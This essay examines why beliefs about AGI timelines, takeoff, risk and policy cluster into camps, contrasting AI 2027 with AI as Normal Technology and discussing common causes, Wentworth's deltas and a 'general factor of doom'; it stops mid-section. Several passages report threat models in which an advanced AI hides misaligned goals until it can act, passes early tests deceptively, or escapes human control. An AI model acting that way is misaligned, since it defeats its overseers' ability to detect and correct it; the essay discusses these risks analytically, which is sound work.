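# Why beliefs about AGI timelines come in packages: a shared underlying model or motivated coherence

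## What needs explaining about AGI timeline camps?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasts of its arrival range from a year or two to many decades away. People who disagree about the date tend to disagree about much else, such as how fast AI would improve afterwards, how dangerous it would be and what governments should do. A camp is a group of people who give similar answers to many of these questions and whose answers differ from those of other groups. A camp's package is the set of answers its members typically give.

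Two texts from April 2025 have come to represent the best-known packages. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes in detail a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI, and Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Twelve days later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades. Both teams have since revised details.

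### The terms of the dispute

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive, ideally a probability distribution rather than a single date. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only his median of 2034 would leave out the 25% probability he places beyond 2045.

Timelines are hard to compare because definitions of AGI vary so much that two people can name dates ten years apart and expect much the same world. Alexander means AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project sets a higher bar, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is based on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor complain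 that we can therefore learn little about practical effects from the forecasters' 95% probability of parity by 2040.

Takeoff is the passage from AGI to AI far beyond human ability. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. A p(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and it can depend heavily on what counts as comparable. Alexander, for example, estimates the risk once AI is powerful enough that people could no longer stop it from eliminating them. He puts a 20% chance on the first such AIs having that goal, given companies' current safety efforts. If they don't, he puts a 30% chance on some other permanent loss, such as an abhorrent regime with AI at its command. His p(doom), if AI becomes that powerful, is therefore 20%, or 44% if those other losses count. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number because there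 is neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate one.

A crux is a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's view on a dispute. The two sides may have different cruxes. Alexander's view depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their essay. They later explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the main limits on AI's power are external, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

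### The two packages

*AI 2027* places its milestones, from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence, within months of one another in 2027. Readers often miss the point in its first footnote that its authors' median date for AGI is somewhat later, because the story follows something like their mode, the single most likely course. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By July, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median for the full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028. His team estimates that events have run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

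Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer a rival date for AGI. When the other team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said pretty much like 2025. They do not expect capabilities to stop improving, but they think the transformation of the economy is decades away, and they doubt that anyone will necessarily know, even afterwards, whether a given system was AGI. So the camps are partly predicting different events, an invention in one case and its spread through society in the other.

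The two sides do disagree about takeoff. In the scenario, each generation of AI speeds up the research behind the next. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes a very fast takeoff slightly less likely, because the forecasters now account for the time it takes to train a model before a new algorithm brings any benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess within hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars. The cars improved through a similar loop of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could exceed the last.

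*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the newest statement from this side, gives more weight to the possibility of self-improvement. Its authors call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure progress towards self-improvement. Calling AI transformative is less of a retreat than it sounds, since the 2025 essay already described electricity and the internet as both transformative and normal. They also see a widening gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers and its progress on open-ended ones. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

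The normal-technology package depends heavily on the belief that adoption is slow. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, users have to learn it, and then firms and laws have to change around it. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity; the gains came when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists slow diffusion first among the six theses it disputes. The group's members think an economy could change much faster. In their second scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), output roughly doubles every year even under a deliberate slowdown, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs.

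Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if companies keep racing, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. He thinks trial and error fails because a capable system with the wrong goals might recognise the mismatch and hide it until hiding no longer mattered. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intent with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. By "speculative" they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Kokotajlo's worry applies to this step, since a system hiding its goals would also behave well in early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, which developers already test for and AI itself helps to detect. They worry more about inequality,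 mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, though both camps worry about concentration of power.

The camps' policies divide along the same lines. *AI 2040* recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means spreading many defences through society to limit harm whatever its source, such as screening orders for synthetic biology or finding the weak points in hospital computers. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that it achieves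 little, because widely available models trail the best by a few months at most. The disagreement makes open-source AI a hard choice for governments, because it strengthens resilience on one view and risks releasing an uncontrollable system on the other. Both camps do support transparency and auditing requirements.

### People outside the two packages

One taxonomy of expert opinion describes three camps. The first expects superintelligence soon and thinks its first owner will dominate everyone else, the second also expects it soon but thinks humanity will lose control of it, and the third expects progress to level off. The first two agree about pace but disagree about p(doom). Kapoor and colleagues instead chart how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. On their chart, many AI chief executives fall in the same corner as some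 of the industry's strongest critics.

Many people don't fit any one camp. The writer Derek Thompson accepts the normal-technology account of jobs and growth but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn elsewhere against mixing their view with its rival, but they allow that someone can coherently accept their economics without their views on safety, because the two sets of arguments barely overlap. Alexander departs from the scenario he co-wrote. His median date for AGI is 2034, and his median estimate is that another ten years will pass before AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. The political scientist Henry Farrell starts from different premises. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, vast systems that process information for whole societies.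 Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) returns to the theme.

### Correlation and coherence

Beliefs about AGI come in packages in two senses that are easy to confuse. Answers correlate across people, so knowing when someone expects AGI helps you guess their view of regulation. Each person's answers also cohere, meaning they support one another or at least do not conflict.

Correlation between people's answers and coherence within each person's views do not imply each other. Suppose a hundred people are asked whether AGI will arrive before 2035 and whether governments should restrict AI development now. If fifty say yes to both and fifty say no to both, the correlation is perfect, but the same split could occur if the second question were unrelated to AI. If twenty-five people instead give each of the four possible pairs of answers, the correlation is zero, yet all hundred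 may hold coherent positions. Those who expect AGI by 2035 may want restrictions because they think there is little time to make AI safe, or oppose them because they fear a rival country would get there first. Those who expect it later may want restrictions because present systems already do harm, or oppose them because they see time to learn before legislating.

The 2025 essays mainly show that each package is coherent, in that a few careful authors can hold it without obvious inconsistency. Surveys are needed to find out whether the answers correlate among experts at large.

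### Two explanations

One explanation is a shared underlying model, in which people work out their answers to many questions from a single belief. Suppose someone believes that AI will soon take over AI research. They would expect progress to accelerate, bringing AGI early and making takeoff fast. That would leave little time to find hidden faults, so they would consider the danger high and think a slowdown has to be in place beforehand to do any good. Someone who believes that progress is limited mainly by organisations, laws and the cost of real-world experiments can just as directly conclude that effects will be gradual, leaving time to correct mistakes and adapt policy along the way. People who share either belief will agree even on questions they have never discussed. If this explanation is right, each package follows by sound reasoning from a disputed premise, and debate should focus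 on that premise.

The other explanation is motivated coherence. People fit their beliefs to one another, or to their group's package, because doing so is comfortable or wins approval, not because the evidence requires it. Someone who has staked a career on warning about AI, or a reputation on countering the hype, has something to lose from a finding that helps the other side, and can sincerely interpret each ambiguous result in their own side's favor. Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters concede in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a subconscious wish to confirm their existing views may have influenced their choice of parameters, though they tried not to look at the results first. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that as evidence about the speed of AI adoption comes in, each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation. Neither remark establishes that motive is the cause, since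 two honest people with different models can also interpret the same result in opposite ways. But if motive is the main cause, agreement within a camp is mostly evidence about the camp rather than about AI.

A third possibility is deference, which means adopting a belief because someone trusted holds it. It can accompany either of the others, since people can pick up the conclusions of a good model this way as easily as the habits of a loyal group. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines. Kokotajlo uses a slower growth rate for AI's help to programmers than his reading of the survey data suggests, partly because two researchers he respects think the growth is slower.

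Agreement is weaker evidence when the people who agree drew on the same source. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If ten experts endorse it independently, even odds become 1,024 to 1, but if all ten took it from one source, the odds become only 2 to 1. Partial overlap also weakens the evidence. When the errors of any two equally good forecasters correlate at 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of about 1.8 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and no crowd, however large, does better than two. This is true even if the shared source is an excellent model, because a flaw in it would mislead everyone who relied on it.

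Agreement among one person's answers calls for the same caution. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same result, and he became somewhat more confident. The three methods used the length of programming task AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Some of that added confidence is justified because the data differ, but all three methods rely on the same model of AI progress, and he guessed the parameters for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries were already thinking along the same lines as their essay. Views people formed before reading the essay are better evidence than views they took from it, but the people who discuss it with Narayanan and Kapoor are not a random sample.

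## How can one belief properly settle many others?

One belief can settle many others if a person uses it as an input each time they work out an answer. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, the philosopher Joshi gives the example of an engineer planning a moon landing who thinks the moon's gravitational acceleration is 2.62 m/s², when it is 1.62 m/s². Her later calculations will be wrong even if she makes no other mistake.

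The engineer's errors all follow from her overestimate of the moon's gravity. A 10-tonne lander needs 16,200 newtons of thrust to hover above the moon, but she plans for 26,200. A tool dropped from 1,000 metres lands after 35 seconds, but she expects 28. The speed of a low orbit is 1,680 metres per second, but she puts it at about 2,130. A colleague with the same wrong value for gravity would agree with her on every figure, even if the two had never spoken. A third engineer who knew the right value would disagree with both of them on every figure. The three could spend weeks arguing about engines and orbits separately, although correcting the value for gravity would settle all their disagreements.

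In Joshi's political example, Bob believes that the state may tax people only to pay for police, courts and a few other public goods. If he is wrong about that, he will also be wrong about the right level of health spending, unemployment insurance and housing subsidies. Joshi does not find this pattern puzzling. He worries mainly about people who hold a package of answers to unrelated questions, and he grants that if one principle lay behind everything two camps dispute, their packages would raise no problem beyond those that any disagreement raises.

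But few principles can settle so many questions alone. Joshi considers the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view might explain why the American left supports both higher minimum wages and racial preferences in university admissions. But someone could hold it and oppose both policies if they agreed with some economists that minimum wages put the least skilled workers out of work, and with some researchers that the preferences harm the students they are meant to help. Gravity settles the engineer's answers only because nobody disputes the rest of her physics. In politics, and in arguments about AI, people dispute the other premises too, so a single belief usually makes a set of answers likely without forcing any of them.

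### Wentworth's deltas

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the AI researcher John Wentworth looks for beliefs of this kind behind disagreements about AI. If two people's pictures of the world were computer programs, identical except that one parameter was 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second, many of their outputs could differ. Wentworth calls such a difference a delta, meaning one or a few small, local differences in belief that account for most of the others. A single delta may lie behind everything two people argue about, even if each argument has its own crux.

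Wentworth looks for a delta by changing one of his own beliefs, working out what else would have to change, and checking whether he ends up with the other person's views. He tried this with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. His best guess at the delta was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at roughly the same concepts. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is probably true and believed Yudkowsky basically rejects it.

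Wentworth takes it for granted that someone will build AI systems that pursue goals and far exceed human ability. If the hypothesis is false and these systems think in concepts that have no equivalents for ours, nobody can give them human values, because they have nothing to represent those values with. They cannot reliably follow instructions either, since they cannot grasp what the words mean to us. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would preserve whatever fitted its own nearest concept, and might replace us with something that fitted equally well and needed fewer resources. Researchers looking inside it would find only loose correlates of human ideas. The AI would also be clever enough to foresee the conflict with humans and hide its aims until it could act on them. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, is one possible exception, because even a very alien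 mind might have that concept. Wentworth considers a p(doom) of 99% entirely reasonable in such a world.

If the hypothesis is true, all of these approaches to safety might work. Changing this one belief changes Wentworth's answers about values, instructions, interpretability, deception and extinction. He thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right where the two differ on it, and that possibility alone adds roughly 10–20 percentage points to his own p(doom).

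But the consequences of a changed belief are not always obvious. One reader replied that an AI with thoroughly alien concepts could not understand our physics books or manipulate us effectively. It would have to rebuild science through slow experiments, the reader argued, which would make it less dangerous for a long time. Wentworth had already called the extreme version a simplification. He expects that human concepts could be translated into the AI's terms, but that the translation would be very long, so instilling it would take great precision. Such an AI could presumably learn from our books, which answers the objection, but disaster is also less certain than in the simplified story.

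Whether minds converge on the same concepts is partly a mathematical question. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two minds that make the same predictions but may explain them differently, and proves which concepts in one mind are guaranteed to have an equivalent in the other. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any one part of the gas reveals the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the details of one part tell you nothing more about a distant part. Only concepts that meet both conditions are guaranteed to translate. Many situations contain no such concept, and the proof doesn't establish whether human values meet the conditions.

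The evidence from real minds is encouraging but incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have most of the concept before they hear the word. They also note that neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret. Researchers have tried to measure how far different networks converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores rise simply because networks get larger. After correcting for this, the overall convergence largely disappeared, though networks still matched on which items are close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) then showed that the correction itself can make overall convergence disappear, so it remains unclear whether networks converge overall.

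In a reply to Wentworth that MIRI summarised in its newsletter, Yudkowsky says he expects AI to share our concepts of the natural world, such as electrons. He expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the makeup of whoever is using them, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values and corrigibility among these. So even clear proof that networks represent images and text alike would not change his mind much. He also suspected that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that machine learning can reliably point an AI at any intended goal, even one it has the concepts for. Wentworth answered that he shares this doubt and rests his hopes on other methods. The two did not agree on the source of their disagreement, though both were looking for it. Wentworth's method can find a change that would make his views resemble Yudkowsky's, but that change need not be the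 difference that actually led them to disagree.

Natural abstraction has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes another of Wentworth's candidates, which has more. According to Wentworth, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that checking a solution is generally easy. If so, people can safely delegate work they could not do themselves, and they could even delegate the work of making AI safe to AI. Buyers would also notice when products are bad, so manufacturers would fix them, and programmers would notice when their tools are slow. Little easy improvement would therefore remain for AI to find in existing software, and takeoff would be smooth.

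Wentworth thinks it is hard to check how good something is. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. He thinks software has similar hidden faults, so once AI can write numerical algorithms better than people, he expects it to make AI hundreds of times more efficient, or more, fairly abruptly. The same belief makes him doubt that people can delegate safety research to AI, since they would not know which faults to look for.

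This delta connects beliefs about refrigerators with beliefs about takeoff, which makes it an attractive explanation but also means it could be wrong in many places. One reader objected that the size of the jump depends mainly on how much better early AIs are than human programmers, regardless of whether the claim about checking is true. Another suggested that a belief with so many consequences should be easy to test on everyday goods. The reply under the post was that such a test is possible but would take a lot of work, because the belief yields weak predictions about many things and precise ones about only a few. Wentworth nevertheless gives Christiano's view approximately zero probability, and the evidence from household goods does not seem to support that much confidence.

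### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the common-cause idea a precise form in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. He held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), storms often follow a drop in a barometer because a fall in air pressure causes both. Once you know that the pressure has fallen, the barometer reading doesn't help you predict a storm, which is just as likely if the barometer is broken.

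Reichenbach's term for this is screening off. A model M screens off belief A from belief B if

P(A and B | M) = P(A | M) × P(B | M)

where the vertical bar means "among those who accept M". For M to count as a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, the same equation must hold among those who reject M, and both beliefs must be more common among those who accept it. (The temperature of a gas screens off one part of it from another in the same way.)

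Suppose that half of a large group accepts M, say the belief that AI will soon take over AI research. Let A be the belief that AGI will arrive before 2035, B that takeoff will be fast, and C that governments should slow AI down. People who accept M hold each of these beliefs with probability 0.8, people who reject it do so with probability 0.2, and nothing else links the beliefs. Half of the group then holds any given belief, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The share that holds both A and B is

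0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34

If the beliefs were unrelated, the share of the group holding both would be 0.25 instead of 0.34. The correlation is this difference divided by the largest value it could take here, (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.36. For comparison, Joshi reports that the heights and weights of male college students correlate at about 0.4. Within each half of the group, the correlation between the beliefs is exactly zero.

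| Number of the three beliefs held | Among those who accept M | Among those who reject M | Whole group | If the beliefs were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 9.6% | 24% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 38.4% | 24% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 51.2% | 26% | 12.5% |

So 26% of the group hold all three beliefs, about twice as many as if the beliefs were independent, and another 26% hold none, which an observer would see as two camps. Learning only that a member expects AGI before 2035 raises the probability that they expect a fast takeoff from 50% to 68%. If you already know that they accept M, the probability is 80% whatever their timeline.

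Nearly half of those who accept M still don't hold all three beliefs. With ten beliefs, only about 11% of those who accept M would hold all ten. That is about 5% of the whole group, which is far more than the 0.1% expected by chance but too few to call a camp. If almost everyone in a large camp agrees on every question, either the common cause is much stronger than in this example or something else is also shaping people's answers.

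Real beliefs can stay correlated even among people who all accept M. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 must also expect it by 2035, and no common cause can screen off two answers when one implies the other. There may also be a second common cause. For example, people who all believe that AI will soon automate research (M) might still differ in how much they trust governments, which would make their answers about regulation and open-source AI correlate. People may also hold M with anything from 1% to 99% confidence. If a survey records only "yes" or "no", some correlation will probably remain among those who said yes.

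Screening off also doesn't prove that M is the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that things that are not common causes can meet the same conditions. If everyone who accepts M, and nobody else, subscribed to a certain newsletter purely for its crossword, subscribing would screen off the beliefs from one another exactly as well as M does, even though it had no influence on any of them.

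### How tightly do the real packages hold together?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two best-known packages much as this account would predict. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call each worldview a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods and predictions that reinforce one another. They warn that anyone who mixes the two risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge". They also accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, like the engineer with her one bad number.

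Narayanan and Kapoor's own bundle centres on the belief that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, which happens slowly however fast capabilities advance. That belief determines which news matters to them. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and they found this strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would have been evidence for or against their view.

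Yet they also concede that people can coherently accept their economic arguments without accepting their views on safety. The two arguments share a few premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Beyond those, the economic argument is that better AI will not remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first giving it the right goals.

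This concession weakens the warning about mixing. What they call a tight bundle looks more like two smaller ones that share a few premises. If superintelligence turned out to be possible, the whole bundle might indeed fail. If companies merely adopted AI faster than expected, the economic conclusions would fail, but much of the safety case could survive. Part of it would fail too, because it relies on organisations testing AI on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and organisations in a hurry might skip that step. Someone who accepts their economics but worries about losing control of AI therefore needs to explain how those views fit together, but the combination isn't a hodgepodge.

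The other camp also names a central belief. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects that within 2–10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that makes their arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. That expectation would explain why the group rejects their claims about speed limits on progress and their doubts about superintelligence, but it is not clear that it could settle all six theses the group disputes. One of these is that society should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. Two people could agree on the chances of self-improvement and still disagree about that thesis, because it depends on how much to sacrifice now for protection against an uncertain danger.

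Narayanan and Kapoor deny that self-improvement is a crux for them, but they add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. So it matters to their view too, though less than to their opponents'. The two camps also share some beliefs, which members of both teams described in a joint article in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). A delta between the camps explains only their disagreements, and they disagree about less than the two original essays suggest.

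### Common causes that are not reasons

A second engineer might know the moon's gravity but be nervous, and add 62% to every thrust figure to be safe. Her figures would match those of the first engineer, who had the wrong value for gravity. In both cases one thing explains all the answers, and once you know it, learning one answer doesn't help you predict the others. But the wrong value is a reason for the first engineer's figures, because if it were correct, they would be too. Nervousness may be sensible in someone who designs landers, but it doesn't support the second engineer's figures in this way, because it isn't evidence about how much thrust a lander needs.

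People's views about AI may have common causes of this second kind. Rob Bensinger, in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), argues that many machine-learning researchers have a general sense that things usually turn out fine, rather than a firm belief that AI will go well. He thinks they also feel that nobody needs to act until the evidence is overwhelming. He describes four habits of mind behind these attitudes: researchers prefer predictions that sound modest, wait for an unmistakable alarm, assume AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think about extinction in an abstract way they would never apply to a personal tragedy.

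Bensinger points to a gap between what researchers say and how they behave. In a mid-2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI having extremely bad long-term effects, such as human extinction, but he saw nothing like that level of concern in the field's public discussion. The figure may overstate how worried researchers are, because only 738 of about 4,271 people replied and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Bensinger changed his wording after a reader pointed this out. Still, if someone puts the risk at 10% and treats it as negligible, their forecast doesn't explain how they act.

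A preference for modest predictions could produce most of a package by itself. Someone who distrusts anything that sounds like science fiction will tend to give a late date for AGI, expect a slow takeoff, put p(doom) low and regard drastic regulation as absurd. These answers would correlate across people even if nobody had reasoned from one to another. Likewise, someone drawn to dramatic possibilities, or impressed by long chains of abstract argument, could arrive at early AGI, fast takeoff and high danger. Bensinger, who works for MIRI, diagnoses only the side he disagrees with, but the same mechanism could equally affect either side.

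An apparent difference in temperament may also be a difference in views about evidence. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, one reader defended modest forecasts by arguing that new technologies always level off and that no existential catastrophe has ever happened. Both are reasons, though the second is weak, since nobody would be alive to make the argument if humanity had already died out. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's point that a cautious accountant assumes half as many drivers will use a new toll bridge as expected, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many. Another reader answered that bridge engineers know what a heavy lorry weighs and can calculate the worst case, whereas nobody knows what an AGI would look like. So a person who trusts track records over theory may be timid, or may have noticed how often theories about new technology have failed. In the second case, their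 preference for track records is itself a belief that others can examine and dispute.

Joshi's discussion of political psychology shows why finding a shared trait does not settle who is right. Some psychologists report that conservatives pay more attention to threats than liberals do. Even if that explained every political disagreement, it would not show that conservatives are mistaken, because the right amount of attention depends on how dangerous the world is. Similarly, if people who worry about AGI turned out to be more anxious in general, they might be exaggerating the danger or be the first to notice it.

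What people have read is another possible common cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who learn them. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and those who find the arguments silly soon stop. A survey that measures familiarity and concern at the same time cannot distinguish these explanations.

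## Which beliefs about AGI ought to go together?

A correlation between two beliefs suggests bias only if it is stronger than the evidence justifies. Heavy rain can cause floods, for example, so expecting both isn't a sign of pessimism. To judge whether a package of beliefs about AGI reflects bias, one therefore needs to know which of the beliefs support one another and which are merely often held by the same people.

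### The general factor of doom

*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) starts from a puzzling survey of climate experts. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) analysed the views of 723 negotiators and scientists on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit climate change were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues.

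This seemed backwards to Heninger, since people who think a problem is severe and the usual remedy inadequate should be more willing to consider another remedy. He guessed that each expert has an overall sense of how badly things will go, a "general factor of doom", and uses it to answer every specific question. He suggested testing this with ominous questions that have no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If experts' answers to many such questions all correlated, this overall sense would be a likely cause.

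The survey only weakly supports his guess. In *The future of geoengineering*, Dannenberg says the result surprised her and adds a second finding, that experts who expected large damage in their home country were more open to geoengineering. Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019), which reports respondents from 153 countries, leads with this second finding. A general feeling of doom should push both answers the same way, so it can't be the whole explanation.

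Readers offered other explanations under Heninger's post. One suggested that pessimistic experts favor deep cuts in emissions and see geoengineering as a competing remedy. The better geoengineering works, the less the cuts matter, so someone convinced that the cuts are vital will tend to doubt geoengineering, and this need not be faulty reasoning. Another reader objected that closing every coal power station would remove at most 20% of emissions, which leaves plenty for geoengineering to do. A third pointed out that the survey measured opposition, and that experts may oppose geoengineering because they think it would work and would relieve the pressure on governments to cut emissions.

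Heninger wondered whether AI safety researchers also answer from a general factor of doom, and listed nine questions:

1. When will AGI arrive?
2. How abrupt will takeoff be?
3. How fragile are good values? Would a slightly different ethical system be nearly as good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a set of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible?
6. Will simple failures of alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) come before catastrophic ones?
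7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

If each question has one gloomy and one cheerful answer, there are 512 possible combinations. Heninger proposed choosing one at random and trying to write a plausible future that fits it. He wrote that the futures people usually describe are plausible too, but that with so much disagreement about each question, it would be surprising if only the all-gloomy and all-cheerful combinations deserved attention.

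He had a vague impression that the answers correlate but no good evidence, and a quick look at a few pairs in a survey of machine-learning researchers showed no obvious correlation. He also accepted that some answers should go together. For example, someone might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect correlations within each group but not between them. He was suspicious of a correlation across all nine questions. He compared it with the halo effect but thought it felt less emotional, because the people involved have detailed arguments.

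### What the shared model explains

Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff and p(doom) should correlate strongly, and that he was surprised they didn't correlate more. Early AGI gives the world less time to prepare, and a fast takeoff gives people less time to react and correct mistakes. Anyone who comes to expect either therefore has a reason to raise their p(doom), regardless of their mood.

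The commenter Leogao went further. He wrote that his answers correlate because they come from one model, and that many of the nine questions test that model in different ways. A combination of answers can be incoherent even if there are separate arguments about each question. He also thought that a community good at finding the truth would agree on most questions and be left with a few cruxes. This argument is weaker, because people who copy one another also come to agree.

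Leogao then answered all nine questions, and his answers are more mixed than a general factor of doom would predict. He leaned towards early AGI, mostly assumed a fast takeoff, expected corrigibility to be hard, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if alignment remains unsolved. But he did not think it would be hard to teach an AI values, and he thought good governance would be relatively easy to design, leaving aside the difficulty of enforcing it. These are one person's answers, though, and the post he was answering had just raised the possibility of bias.

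Richard Korzekwa replied to Kokotajlo with the most useful objection in the discussion. He agreed that one view could produce many gloomy answers. On this view, researchers following current methods will by default stumble into AGI with little warning. It implies early AGI and fast takeoff, and it also makes alignment harder, failure at the first attempt more costly and coordination more difficult. But Korzekwa named four other beliefs that often accompany these and that the shared view doesn't explain:

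- Warning shots, meaning smaller AI disasters that reveal the danger, will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody, somewhere, will put vast resources into building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, built for particular tasks, has almost no strategic importance.
- The cost of computing will keep falling at about its usual rate.

Early AGI might leave narrow AI too little time to matter, but according to Korzekwa, people hold the stronger belief that nothing short of superintelligence can steer the world very far. He thought that a broader principle, that AI, institutions and civilisations are all hard to align, might explain part of the second list, but he still doubted the case for strong correlations. Kokotajlo quibbled with some details but basically agreed. He wrote that the four beliefs should in theory correlate only mildly with timelines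 and takeoff, and that measuring how strongly they do in practice would help show how much bias there is.

People can still have good reasons for Korzekwa's four beliefs. In a written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how the world would react to increasingly powerful AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that governments had noticed Covid, yet they let drug regulators work slowly and did not rush to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of their doses. This is evidence that institutions fail to act on warnings. But it has no bearing on how hard AGI is to build, so it can't explain why people who distrust institutions in this way would also expect AGI soon.

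### Does a slow takeoff bring AGI sooner?

In his reply to Heninger, Kokotajlo wrote that slower takeoff causes earlier AGI, and also that slower takeoff correlates with later AGI. Another reader queried the apparent contradiction, but Kokotajlo meant both claims.

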